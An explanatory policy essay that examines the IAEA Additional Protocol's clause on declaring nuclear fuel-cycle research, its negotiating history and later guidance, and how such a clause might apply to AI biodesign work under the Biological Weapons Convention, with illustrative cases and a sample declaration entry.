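# Nuclear research declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for declaring AI biodesign work

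## The Additional Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI biodesign

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It supplements a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA accounts for and inspects the state's nuclear material. The Protocol follows a 1997 model text and expands both what the state must report and where inspectors may go. One clause requires the state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes from uranium mining through enrichment and reactor use to waste storage) even when the research involves no nuclear material for inspectors to measure.

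Biology has a similar problem. Researchers use AI models to design proteins and other biological molecules, much of that work happens on computers, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Whether states could declare this work as they declare nuclear fuel-cycle research depends on the details of the Additional Protocol, many of which are products of its history.

### Safeguards before and after Iraq

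The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that the IAEA's Statute defines; ore does not count. The main tool is nuclear material accountancy, in which operators measure and record what they hold, the state reports the figures, and inspectors check them, so that a missing quantity shows up. The diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 designed the system to track nuclear material because they regarded obtaining that material as the main hurdle to a bomb, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy.

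Within those limits it worked. The same history reports no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT safeguards agreement. In safeguards terms, inspectors could check that a state's declaration was correct but had few means of checking that it was complete. Their routine access was limited to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The Agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but people came to see that as confrontational, and before 1993 it had carried out only one, at the invitation of a Romanian government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. A state could also build most of a new plant without telling the Agency, since the standard rules required it to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

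After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. Part of the programme was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where the Agency had been inspecting three declared facilities. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and run equipment for enriching uranium with electromagnets. Larger plants, some unfinished, were at undeclared sites around the country.

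Much of Iraq's programme involved no nuclear material. Workshops machined magnet poles and ion sources, made diffusion barriers, and built and balanced centrifuge rotors. Rosenthal and colleagues judge this work so specialised that it would have pointed to a hidden programme if the Agency had known of it, but Iraq had no duty to report it. The research clause and a companion clause on manufacturing were a response to that gap.

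North Korea added urgency. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign, but swipe samples from the plant's glove boxes indicated several campaigns. The Agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused, so the Agency could not resolve the discrepancy that its existing powers had allowed it to detect.

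The Agency and its member states took until 1997 to repair the safeguards system. An advisory group sent the Director General its recommendations in April 1993, and that November the Agency's secretariat announced a two-year programme to assess them, which became known as Programme 93+2. Its staff separated the measures the Agency could introduce under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at declared facilities, from those that needed new consent from states. Committee 24, a negotiating body open to every member state, worked on a draft protocol containing the second group from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Agency's Board of Governors approved the committee's text on 15 May 1997. This model protocol is not binding by itself, because each state has to conclude its own. Ninety NPT members had done so by March 2009.

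The Protocol's designers also borrowed from another weapons treaty. In 1993 the advisory group urged the Agency to draw on the newly concluded Chemical Weapons Convention, including its rules on managed access, which let inspectors answer their question while the state shields sensitive information. India replied that the chemical treaty was still in its infancy, and Mexico said that its legal framework did not directly apply because it dealt with a different field. The finished Protocol still included an article on managed access. Negotiators can evidently adopt an idea from another weapons treaty despite the objection that it belongs to a different field, which any biological version of the research clause would probably face too.

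In 1994 the United States assumed that the wider declaration would cover dual-use work, such as advanced laser research and the testing of high explosives. But the equipment lists in the final text of the Additional Protocol contain no dual-use items. Leaving them out was one of the concessions made to reach a deal with states that worried about cost and the burden on industry. This is an awkward precedent for biology, where almost every tool or technique has more than one use.

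### What the Protocol added

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) added to the information a state must provide and to the access inspectors have. A state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, report on its uranium mines and its exports of specified equipment, and set out its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site and, on narrower grounds, other locations the state has declared. The Protocol's term for such a visit is complementary access.

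Research comes first on the list of things to declare. Article 2.a.(i) requires a general description, and the location, of "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities not involving nuclear material". It applies wherever the work takes place, provided that the state funds it, specifically authorises it, controls it or has someone else do it on the state's behalf. (Basic science is among the exclusions.)

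The Additional Protocol asks states to declare some research that involves no uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which advises states on filling in the forms, explains that some equipment "can be developed to an advanced level without the introduction of nuclear material". One example is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which reactors and bombs depend on, becomes more concentrated near the centre. Most of the difficulty lies in the machine, and engineers can make a rotor, balance it and run it at speed for months before any uranium goes in. The guidelines also list pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors, which reprocessing plants use to separate plutonium from dissolved spent fuel by bringing liquids into contact. Inspectors who follow only the material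 would learn of such projects when much of the engineering is already done.

The same guidelines present the research declaration as one part of a larger body of information, which also includes the state's reports, under its safeguards agreement, on research that does use nuclear material. The declaration clause was always an extension to the system of accounts for that material.

### Biological weapons and AI biodesign

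The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, which it defines by purpose. A laboratory may grow the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to harm people. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which tried to negotiate a verification protocol, drafted text listing a wide range of lawful purposes, including industry, agriculture, medicine and research. States never adopted the draft, so the treaty has no inspectorate. Members instead exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on matters such as laboratories and biodefence research, but nobody is responsible for checking them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes this system as relying on voluntary information-sharing between states, with no central body like the IAEA.

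AI biodesign is the use or development of AI models to design biological sequences, molecules or organisms. Many of these are biological AI models, trained mainly on data such as protein or genome sequences, roughly as a language model is trained on text. A user might enter a protein sequence and get its predicted shape, or enter a target and get a list of new proteins that should bind to it. The output is a file, so somebody still has to make the molecule and test whether it works as predicted.

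AI systems can design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural versions do, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research on AI risks. This ability is useful for developing drugs, but it also raises concerns about misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had safeguards of any kind. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone can download them. The study rated what the tools might enable and did not count harmful projects.

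Design work also leaves fewer physical signs than laboratory work. Growing a dangerous pathogen requires containment rooms, culture equipment and waste treatment, while a design team needs computers, which look the same whatever runs on them and which it can rent from a company in another country. *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues in its discussion of American biosafety rules that some experiments now happen on laptops and that oversight based only on containment misses most current research.

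*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Training a very large biological model would need more hardware and be easier to notice, but plenty of design work consists of running a model that someone else has trained.

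The Additional Protocol's research clause invites comparison with AI biodesign because its drafters had to cover skilled work that comes before the dangerous object exists and that an inspector with a measuring instrument would miss. They required states to describe that work. The IAEA has since advised states to also report computer-based studies of fuel-cycle processes, including simulations, so the nuclear precedent already extends to declaring computational work.

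A centrifuge project must eventually use uranium to contribute to a weapon, and the rest of the safeguards system counts uranium. Biodesign has no equivalent material to count. A pathogen can be grown from a sample too small to see, and a sequence can be copied without the original going missing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists IAEA accounting among the "partial models" for biology and adds that digital and biological artifacts are far harder to account for than fissile material. A declaration of biological research therefore could not be checked against material accounts.

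### The IAEA as a model in earlier proposals

Academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper defends the model and notes that a new body could start small, since the IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A survey by Maas and Villalobos, summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), found that the IAEA was one of the most frequent examples in proposals for an institution that enforces rules on AI.

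Most of this literature focuses on the IAEA's inspections and material accountancy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency a "vital role model" and suggests identity checks on cloud customers, chips that report on their own use, and audits of data centres as counterparts to its cameras, sampling and material accountancy. Substituting hardware for uranium is reasonable for the largest AI models, whose training needs thousands of specialised chips, and it is the standard reply to critics who say that software is too intangible to safeguard. It helps much less with a design model that a university group can run on a few machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues for checking chips but concedes that algorithms and data are harder to track, a limitation that may matter more for biodesign than the paper's case for checking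 chips.

Other objections concern the Agency itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports two common ones: that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement and that AI develops faster than institutions respond. Several of the proposals it covers would combine functions from multiple existing bodies.

The best-known proposal in biology is Kazakhstan's. President Tokayev told the UN General Assembly in September 2020 that states should set up an International Agency for Biological Safety based on the BWC, as the blog *Arms Control Law* reported at the time. In a working paper for BWC members, Kazakhstan (2024) described discussions comparing such an agency with the IAEA and with the bodies for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties. Its foreign ministry was still promoting the plan at a seminar in Almaty in October 2025, according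 to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. An undated paper from the World Academy of Art and Science, *The Biology for Peace Program*, also proposes a counterpart to the IAEA, for research against contagious disease and other shared tasks, but holds that the verification apparatus, which at the IAEA includes research declarations, "need not be replicated" in biology.

Nobody appears to have worked out in detail what Article 2.a.(i) would look like for AI or for biology. The nearest attempts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban some AI research and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

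Scher's later catalogue of 28 ways to check such a ban comes closer to the nuclear clause. Organisations likely to do forbidden research would declare themselves to the verifying authority and might have to register their research plans in advance. He also thinks the IAEA's practice of reading the open scientific literature would adapt easily to AI. But his declarations are meant to help enforce a ban, and they come with continuous supervision, in some cases by auditors who work full time inside the organisation. Fuel-cycle research under Article 2.a.(i) is lawful. The state describes it, updates the description once a year, and can expect inspectors at a declared laboratory outside a nuclear site only if the Agency needs to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

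## Which research has to be declared

A state uses the definition in Article 18.a of the Additional Protocol to decide whether a project belongs in its research declaration. The definition lists seven areas of the fuel cycle, states in a short phrase how research must relate to them, and then excludes several kinds of work. It suits nuclear engineering fairly well, but in biology the exclusions would remove much of what a declaration ought to contain.

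### The seven areas and the exclusions

The IAEA's model text lists research on conversion (changing uranium from one chemical form to another), enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (small assemblies for studying chain reactions) and reprocessing. It also lists research on processing intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, an isotope that can also fuel a bomb. Repackaging such waste, or preparing it for storage without separating any elements, does not count. Uranium mining is not on the list because states report mines under a separate clause. The list also omits the design of nuclear weapons.

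According to Rosenthal and colleagues, an early draft also included particle accelerators and waste containing nuclear material of any kind. Egypt and Slovakia proposed dropping the reporting of research that involves no nuclear material.

Research falls under the definition if it is "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of a listed area. The word "specifically" narrows this definition, but "any" widens it, and the IAEA tells states in its 2004 guidelines to read it broadly. Work to improve an existing process counts. So does the part of a larger project that uses no nuclear material, even when other parts do. Under "reactors", the Agency also wants states to declare research on managing and disposing of spent fuel.

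States need not declare theoretical or basic scientific research. They can also leave out research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance.

### The two-question test

The first guidelines, from 1997, mostly repeated the treaty's wording on research. Both the states and the Agency found they needed clearer guidance, and the revision that began in mid-2002 produced a test. In the 2004 text, the IAEA admits that the guidance cannot cover every case and that states must still use judgement.

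The Agency starts from a definition of basic research. Such research aims to add to scientific knowledge, and no application motivates it, although its results may turn out to have one. To decide whether a project fits that description, the state asks two questions:

1. Would the research, if it succeeded, have a direct application?
2. Does that application relate directly, wholly or in part, to developing one of the processes or systems in Article 18.a?

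If both answers are yes, the state should declare the project. The guidelines give the example of a chemist who measures reaction rates to help develop a way to reprocess spent fuel. That work has a direct application that is on the list. Another chemist does similar research to recover a medical radioisotope from irradiated material. The state can leave her work out because its direct application is medical.

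Two chemists might use the same glassware, one to develop a reprocessing plant and the other to make isotopes for hospitals. Even a definition built on a list of processes therefore depends on the researcher's purpose in borderline cases. This is tolerable in nuclear chemistry because researchers usually know which purpose their work serves.

The same questions determine whether computer work has to be declared. Article 18.a does not mention computers, but a simulation can have a direct application as easily as a laboratory experiment can, so the IAEA advises states to report feasibility studies and computer-based studies that address the development of a listed area. In the guidelines' sample declaration, an imaginary state called Ruritania reports research that is far from producing any hardware. One entry is a university's software package for calculating how nuclear fuel burns up in a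 reactor and which by-products accumulate. Another is a comparison of nuclear waste strategies that has so far involved only reading the literature and defining the project.

Safety research caused difficulty because the treaty does not exclude it but does exclude research on health effects and maintenance, which overlaps with it. The Agency treats safety as part of designing the process. A reactor needs a way to remove heat if it loses coolant, and a plant handling fissile material needs equipment and procedures that prevent an accidental chain reaction, so research on either is research on the process. States need not report a study of the long-term effects of low radiation doses on people, because it does not develop a process.

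Some of the distinctions are fine. Research on instruments for controlling a reactor must be declared, but research on a device that checks the reactor's coolant pipes for damage need not be, because it counts as maintenance. The Agency recommends that states consult it when they are unsure whether to declare a project.

### What later guidance changed

The test has not changed. The IAEA's catalogue lists the 2004 edition of the guidelines. In its general guidance on safeguards agreements and additional protocols, first issued in 2012, the IAEA restates the duty to declare research and again tells states to ask when in doubt, but it adds no test.

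The advice on borderline cases did change. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) reports that the research declaration causes more confusion than any other. One reason is that many researchers consider their work basic. The guide encourages states to declare a project if they are unsure whether it is basic or applied. It also suggests asking researchers whether their activity contributes to the development or improvement of a listed process, which is a broader test than whether it has a direct application. The US Department of Energy put a small program online that takes researchers through such questions.

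The IAEA describes its guidelines as advice and the Protocol as the only legally binding text, and the 2016 guide has no legal status either. But the advice to declare when in doubt is easy to follow in the nuclear field, which has seven listed areas and a limited number of laboratories that work on them. An extra entry takes only a paragraph. The advice would be harder to follow in biology, which has far more laboratories and where almost any project that uses a protein model could raise doubt about whether to declare it.

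### A general protein model

The BWC contains no list of processes, so the second question can't be answered until someone writes one. Suppose, for illustration, that a biological counterpart to Article 18.a listed only one process: designing or altering the proteins or genomes of viruses.

ESM3 is a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. In *Science* in January 2025, its developers described using it to generate a new fluorescent protein. Biologists attach such proteins to other molecules as glowing labels. The new protein's sequence matched its nearest known relative's at only 58% of positions.

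The developers could truthfully say that research of this sort has no direct application in particular, or that it has hundreds, including enzymes, drugs and sensors. The question about the list doesn't help either. Viral proteins are proteins, so the model is of some use for the listed process, and under the words "in part" the state would have to declare it along with every other general protein model. If officials emphasized "directly" instead, the state wouldn't have to declare ESM3 or any of the others. Either way, the test gives the same answer for the whole class, so it can't pick out the few models that matter.

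Ruritania's reactor software does not raise this problem, because a program that calculates the burn-up of nuclear fuel has little other use. But nuclear engineers also rely on general methods, and one entry in the sample declaration shows how the IAEA deals with one. A university has developed a way of separating stable isotopes with lasers, and Ruritania declares a study of whether the method could be adapted to enrich uranium. The entry covers a project that studies the general technique for use in a listed process, and it mentions the university's earlier work only as background.

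Applied to biology, that approach would require declaring a project to adapt ESM3 for designing viral proteins, but not ESM3 itself. I think this is the most useful part of the nuclear definition for biologists, but it depends on adaptation taking substantial work.

Ruritania's feasibility study alone takes about two years, whereas a biologist can adapt a protein model in days, or may only need to type a different request.

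### A defence laboratory's vaccine model

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, a genome model. They trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells as a precaution. Suppose a defence laboratory adapts such a model with its own data to help choose viral proteins for a vaccine.

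This project has a direct application that falls within the listed process. The two questions work as the Agency intended. But Article 18.a also excludes medical applications, which include vaccines, so a state that had copied the nuclear wording would not have to declare the project.

Nuclear negotiators could exclude medical research because medicine is a small part of nuclear technology. Medicine is a large part of biology, and the same exclusion there would leave out most of the work that an outsider would want to know about. The exclusion for health effects would create a similar gap, because research on how a virus harms people is useful to both vaccine and weapons programmes, whereas research on how radiation harms people does not help anyone build a reactor. A definition for biology would have to drop both exclusions, or at least not apply them to defence laboratories.

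The Agency's reasoning about safety would transfer more easily. Filtering a model's training data or testing its safeguards is part of developing the model, just as work on emergency cooling is part of developing a reactor, so a laboratory would describe that work together with the model.

### A general-purpose agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes. In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described one such system, the Virtual Lab, in *Nature*. The system ran a general language model, GPT-4o, as several agents with different roles, such as immunologist and critic. With some direction from a human researcher, the agents worked out a procedure that combined three existing protein tools. The team used it to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Two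 showed promising binding in laboratory tests.

OpenAI developed GPT-4o for many direct applications, such as conversation and programming, but designing viral proteins is at most a remote one, so a state would reasonably answer no to the second question. The nanobody project targets a virus without altering one, so it falls outside the illustrative entry. If the same AI agents worked on a vaccine protein, that work would fall inside the entry, and the state would have to declare the use of the agents, provided that somebody recognised it as a project. The IAEA asks for descriptions at the level of programmes or projects, but an afternoon's work with an agent may never have a title or a budget to identify it as one.

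The test is best at catching the narrowest of the three systems. A laboratory that adapts a model for one virus has an obvious application to report, while a company that trains a much more capable general-purpose model has no single one. The company might also claim the exclusion for basic research. The Agency defines such research by its motive, and a team that trains a model on all known genomes can truthfully say that it wants to learn how genomes work. The ESM3 paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, is largely basic science, as its title suggests.

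Following the 2016 advice to declare doubtful cases would bring these models back into scope, along with nearly everything else. There are hundreds of biological AI tools, not counting the projects that use them.

### Processes and purposes

The difficulty arises because the Protocol lists activities, while the BWC defines its scope by purpose. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. Few organisations do research on enrichment, so the Protocol can list it, require states to describe all the research they support on it, and leave the question of purpose for later. A list of biological processes long enough to include the worrying ones would also cover a large amount of ordinary medicine and agriculture.

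The negotiators in Committee 24 had a smaller version of this argument when they drew up the list of manufacturing activities that states must report. One draft had two alternatives in brackets: equipment "capable of" enriching nuclear material and equipment "for" enriching it. Rosenthal and colleagues record that the United States wanted to cover machines that were built for lighter isotopes but could be adapted to uranium or plutonium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology with that potential. In the debate on exports, the United States objected to "capable of", "designed for" and "intended for" because all three depended on what the exporting country believed, and asked for technical parameters instead.

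A purpose clause can let a state avoid reporting relevant work. One proposed text covered the manufacture of heavy water, which some reactors use to sustain the chain reaction, "for nuclear reactor use". Australia and others pointed out that a state with a heavy-water plant but no reactor of the right type could then claim to have nothing to report. The committee dropped the phrase. When Australia said it now expected reports on heavy water for all purposes, Germany answered that consensus sometimes benefits from not being very explicit.

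The committee resolved this by referring to physical specifications. A hot cell, for example, is a shielded room for handling radioactive material by remote control. Under the IAEA's annex to the final text, its construction must be reported if it has a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to half a metre of dense concrete, which an official can check with a tape measure and a drawing.

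### Declaring by purpose or by capability

Instead of using a list of processes, states could declare AI biodesign according to the programme it serves. They might report all such work in their biodefence programmes, whatever model the researchers used. This fits the logic of the BWC, whose confidence-building measures already cover biodefence research. The rule would apply to the defence laboratory's vaccine model without any argument about direct application, and to a general agent as soon as the same laboratory started using one.

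It would miss ESM3, which a private company developed outside any such programme. It would also miss a weapons project that its sponsors had classified as public health, and the heavy-water dispute suggests that states would look for categories that let them avoid declaring work. There would be some over-reporting too, since routine vaccine production by a military medical service would fill much of a state's declaration.

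The other substitute is to declare models by what they can do, which requires a measure of capability. Governments have so far mostly used training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training took more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 each took more than 10²⁴ operations, so a rule like this would have covered both, including the general protein model for which the two-question test fails.

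The biological threshold would probably not have covered the defence laboratory, because adapting a finished model takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it. It would not cover a general language model either, since most of such a model's training data is not biological. The order had a separate threshold for models of all kinds, but it was a thousand times higher. The biological threshold would also cover large models of no concern, such as one trained only on crop genomes. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, and it gets rougher as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it.

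Testing the models directly would be more accurate, but a developer learns the results only after training. An agent's results also depend on which tools its user has connected, so they can change after the test, unlike the shielding of a hot cell.

For work that a state runs or pays for, purpose is a better starting point than a capability threshold. States would declare projects, as they do under the Protocol, and officials could decide which ones to declare without testing a model. A capability threshold could then add the few large models that belong to no programme. The two rules together would still not cover a small specialised model from a university group outside any declared programme.

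### Who can change the definition

Any threshold for AI models would need regular revision. The Protocol has a quick procedure for revising its lists, but that procedure does not cover the definition of research.

Under Article 16.b, the IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the two annexes, which list manufacturing activities and traded equipment. It acts on the advice of an expert working group open to all member states. Amendments take effect four months after the Board adopts them, without states having to ratify them.

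Several governments disliked this idea during the negotiation. Spain and Mexico were not always on the Board, so they wanted the General Conference, where every member of the Agency has a seat, to approve changes too. Egypt, Syria and others wanted each state to decide for itself whether to accept amendments. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Agency's secretariat answered that technical agreements increasingly allowed changes without every party's consent. Belgium worried about a protocol in which each state picked its own obligations, and suggested the expert group as a compromise.

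The definition of research is in the Protocol's main text, which the Board cannot change. The Protocol has no article for amending that text because the negotiators relied on the amendment rules in each state's safeguards agreement. Adding an eighth area to Article 18.a would therefore mean changing the protocols state by state. Similarly, if the Board adds a substance to the Agency's definition of nuclear material, the addition applies under a state's protocol only once that state accepts it.

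The IAEA has adapted the research clause through guidance. Its advice on simulations required no amendment because the phrase "any process or system development aspect" was broad enough to cover them. Guidance can interpret the seven areas but cannot add to them, and a state that disagrees with it can rely on the treaty text instead. The IAEA has few other options. For example, states did not agree to report the production of tritium, beryllium and boron-10, although all three are relevant to nuclear weapons, so the IAEA can only note that states may volunteer the information.

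A biological agreement would do better to reverse the arrangement. The treaty text would set a broad duty to declare AI biodesign, and an annex would hold the thresholds and examples, which experts could revise as models changed. Governments would have to trust whoever controlled the annex. The BWC has no board to take on that role, and Spain and Mexico objected even to the IAEA Board, on which they sat only some of the time.

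## Who declares and what an entry contains

The Additional Protocol places the duty to declare on the state, even when a university or company does the research. The strength of that duty depends on the state's connection to the work.

Article 2.a.(i) imposes a firm duty to declare research in any of the definition's seven areas, anywhere in the world, if the state funds it, specifically authorises it, controls it or has it done on its behalf. For research with no such connection, Article 2.b.(i) says the state must make only "every reasonable effort" to provide the same kind of description. This weaker duty is limited to research within the state's territory on enrichment, reprocessing, or the processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233. If a company designs a new reactor with no state involvement, the work need not appear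 in either declaration.

The IAEA interprets a state's connection to research broadly. Its 2004 guidelines give ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples. In the sample declarations from the imaginary country of Ruritania, a privately funded study of laser enrichment is listed as state-linked research because a government laboratory carries it out. The same list includes a comparison of waste strategies, although the work takes place in another imaginary country, Uratopia, with Ruritanian specialists taking part.

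The University of Ruritania appears in both declarations. Its reactor software, which a ministry helps sponsor, goes under Article 2.a.(i), and its design study for a reprocessing system goes under Article 2.b.(i). According to the guidelines, the two categories are sometimes hard to tell apart.

### Why private research got a weaker duty

The first draft of the Protocol called for declarations of all research, public and private, "to the extent known to" the state. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany told the Agency's Board in December 1995 that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" planned and financed nuclear work, most of it without registration or a licence. Germany wanted to know which information a state had to supply without fail.

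The Agency's secretariat responded in its third draft by dividing research by subject. States would report all work on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, whoever did it, but would report work in the other areas only if the state owned, funded or authorised it. Canada said it would have difficulty providing the information. Japan said that governments could not usually obtain such information from companies or guarantee that it was correct, and proposed that states make reasonable endeavours within their existing laws.

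Some governments wanted a more general exception. When Committee 24 began work in July 1996, Germany proposed making the whole duty to provide information subject to each state's laws, and Belgium suggested "in accordance with its constitution" as one possible wording. The secretariat replied that a state could then neutralise the Protocol by passing a law. That October it reminded the committee that, under international law, a state that joins a treaty undertakes to bring its own law into line and cannot use that law as an excuse for breaking the treaty.

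A practical problem lay behind the constitutional argument. The older safeguards agreements contained no exception for national constitutions because they mostly concerned operators whom governments already regulated closely. A professor who designs a separation process on paper, by contrast, may hold no nuclear licence. Industrial safety rules might apply to the building, but Germany and others argued that these rules did not give a government enough authority to demand the information, and the committee agreed. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee wanted to avoid both a much weaker Protocol and a large expansion of state control over private activity.

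Germany proposed moving private research to a separate clause, under which states would make every reasonable effort to provide information when the Agency asked. The United States and most other speakers opposed this, but Canada observed that if the duty was only to make a reasonable effort, nobody would need to mention constitutions. The chairman's next draft moved private research to a separate clause but required states to report it without waiting for a request, and kept the limit to the three sensitive areas.

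In January 1997 nobody objected to removing private research from Article 2.a.(i), although Mexico thought "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted the phrase understood as a serious obligation, and the chairman agreed that it implied a very serious effort. When Algeria again asked for a reference to its legislation, Germany changed its earlier position on national law and answered that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the Protocol.

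That draft still covered state-linked research only inside the country. The final text covers it "anywhere", so Ruritania has to report its part in the Uratopian study.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that states may not use current or future laws to withhold information, and must pass any laws they need to provide it. A biological agreement would face Germany's objection sooner than the nuclear one did. A laboratory often needs a permit to handle a dangerous virus, but a team that designs viral proteins on a computer generally needs no permit.

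### How a government finds out

A government can declare only the research it knows about. The IAEA's 2016 guide describes three ways for the national safeguards authority to collect reports. The authority can contact researchers itself, ask other ministries to gather the information from the bodies they deal with and pass it on, or have those ministries explain the requirements while researchers report directly to the authority. The authority should then check the reports before sending them to the IAEA.

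The guide recommends finding researchers who hold no nuclear licence by searching scientific publications, company websites and patent applications, and by sending questionnaires to universities and firms. It also suggests asking research organisations about projects that have moved to a spin-off company. One country's authority sends a yearly reminder to the previous year's declarants and asks whether they know of anyone else who should report. Another country, which once had a nuclear weapons programme, paid a university to research the old facilities and attached the results to its first declaration.

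This can be slow even in a well-organised country. The guide describes one with a medium-sized nuclear programme, strict laws and a powerful authority. The country needed a few years to prepare for its Additional Protocol, partly because it had to change its nuclear law and regulations.

The United States collects its reports through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. Under the *Reporting requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone doing state-linked research of the relevant kind must fill in Form AP-3, and anyone doing private research in the three sensitive areas must fill in Form AP-4. Private laboratories have this duty to the US government even though the United States has promised the IAEA only a reasonable effort on private research.

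A Federal Register notice cites the Additional Protocol Implementation Act, passed by Congress, as the legal authority for the forms. The bureau's rules apply to people and places throughout the country, with exceptions listed on its page *U.S. Additional Protocol*. Holders of nuclear licences use the same forms but report under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. The bureau's rules do not apply to locations of the Departments of Energy, Defense and State or of the Central Intelligence Agency.

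A university laboratory that is unsure what to send can use the flow chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Locations*. Along with the research form, the laboratory submits contact details and a certificate in which a responsible official states that the information is true and complete to the best of his or her knowledge. The bureau's bulletin *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008) lists the details it wants about the research, including the location's coordinates, the buildings involved, and how far the work has progressed from a theoretical design to a prototype.

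Reports for each calendar year are due by 31 January of the following year, three and a half months before the government's own declaration is due in Vienna. A laboratory with nothing new to report can send a short form saying so.

If the Agency asks for more detail about an entry, the bureau forwards the request, and the laboratory has 15 days to answer. The bureau can also ask its own questions to check compliance. Researchers have 30 days to answer those, according to the rule on *Compliance review*, as reprinted by Lexaris.

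The number of respondents is small. The government expected about 129 when it was preparing the rules. The bureau put the figure at 549 in a December 2023 notice, *Additional Protocol to the U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, and estimated that a response took between 23 minutes and six hours. Both counts include mines, manufacturers and exporters, so the number of research laboratories must be lower. A comparable system for biology would have to cover several thousand companies and university departments in the United States alone.

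### What goes into an entry

The state fills in a table with one row for each project at each location. The columns cover the fuel-cycle stage, the location, a general description and any comments. A reference column links the entry to related ones, such as the one for the building where the work takes place or the previous year's version. Nearly all states that had declared anything before 2004 followed the guidelines.

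Most of an entry's content is in the general description. The IAEA asks for the project's title and number, the state's connection to it, and a brief account of the work. The state also gives the objectives and how far the researchers have met them, the intended application if it is not obvious, and any partner organisation abroad. It can note where it would want to manage inspectors' access. The IAEA says it does not need technical details.

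The table below compares an entry for Ruritania's reactor software with one for an invented biodesign project. The biodesign entry takes its "stage" from the imaginary list used earlier, and no existing agreement requires an entry like it.

| Field | Reactor software (IAEA's sample entry) | Vaccine protein (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Reactors | Designing or altering viral proteins |
| Location | Engineering School, University of Ruritania, with building and street address | Defence Medical Institute, Ruritania, with building and street address; computing rented from a company with data centres in three countries |
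| Title and number | Generalized computer simulation package, UR/GCSP/01 | Heat-stable vaccine protein, DMI-27-04 |
| State's connection | A ministry sponsors the project together with a group of private utilities | The defence ministry pays for the whole project |
| Work | Calculating fuel burn-up and the build-up of by-products in several types of reactor core | Adapting a publicly released protein model with the institute's own measurements, then using it to propose changes to the surface protein of a common cold virus |
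| Objective | A better reactor code, so that operators can get more energy from fuel without reducing safety margins | A vaccine protein that keeps its shape without refrigeration |
| Progress | Three-year project, due to finish in June 2003 | Model adapted; 60 designs chosen for testing; no results yet |
| Application | An advanced scheme for managing reactor fuel | A vaccine for military and civilian use |
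| Foreign partner | None named | The University of Uratopia makes and tests the proteins |
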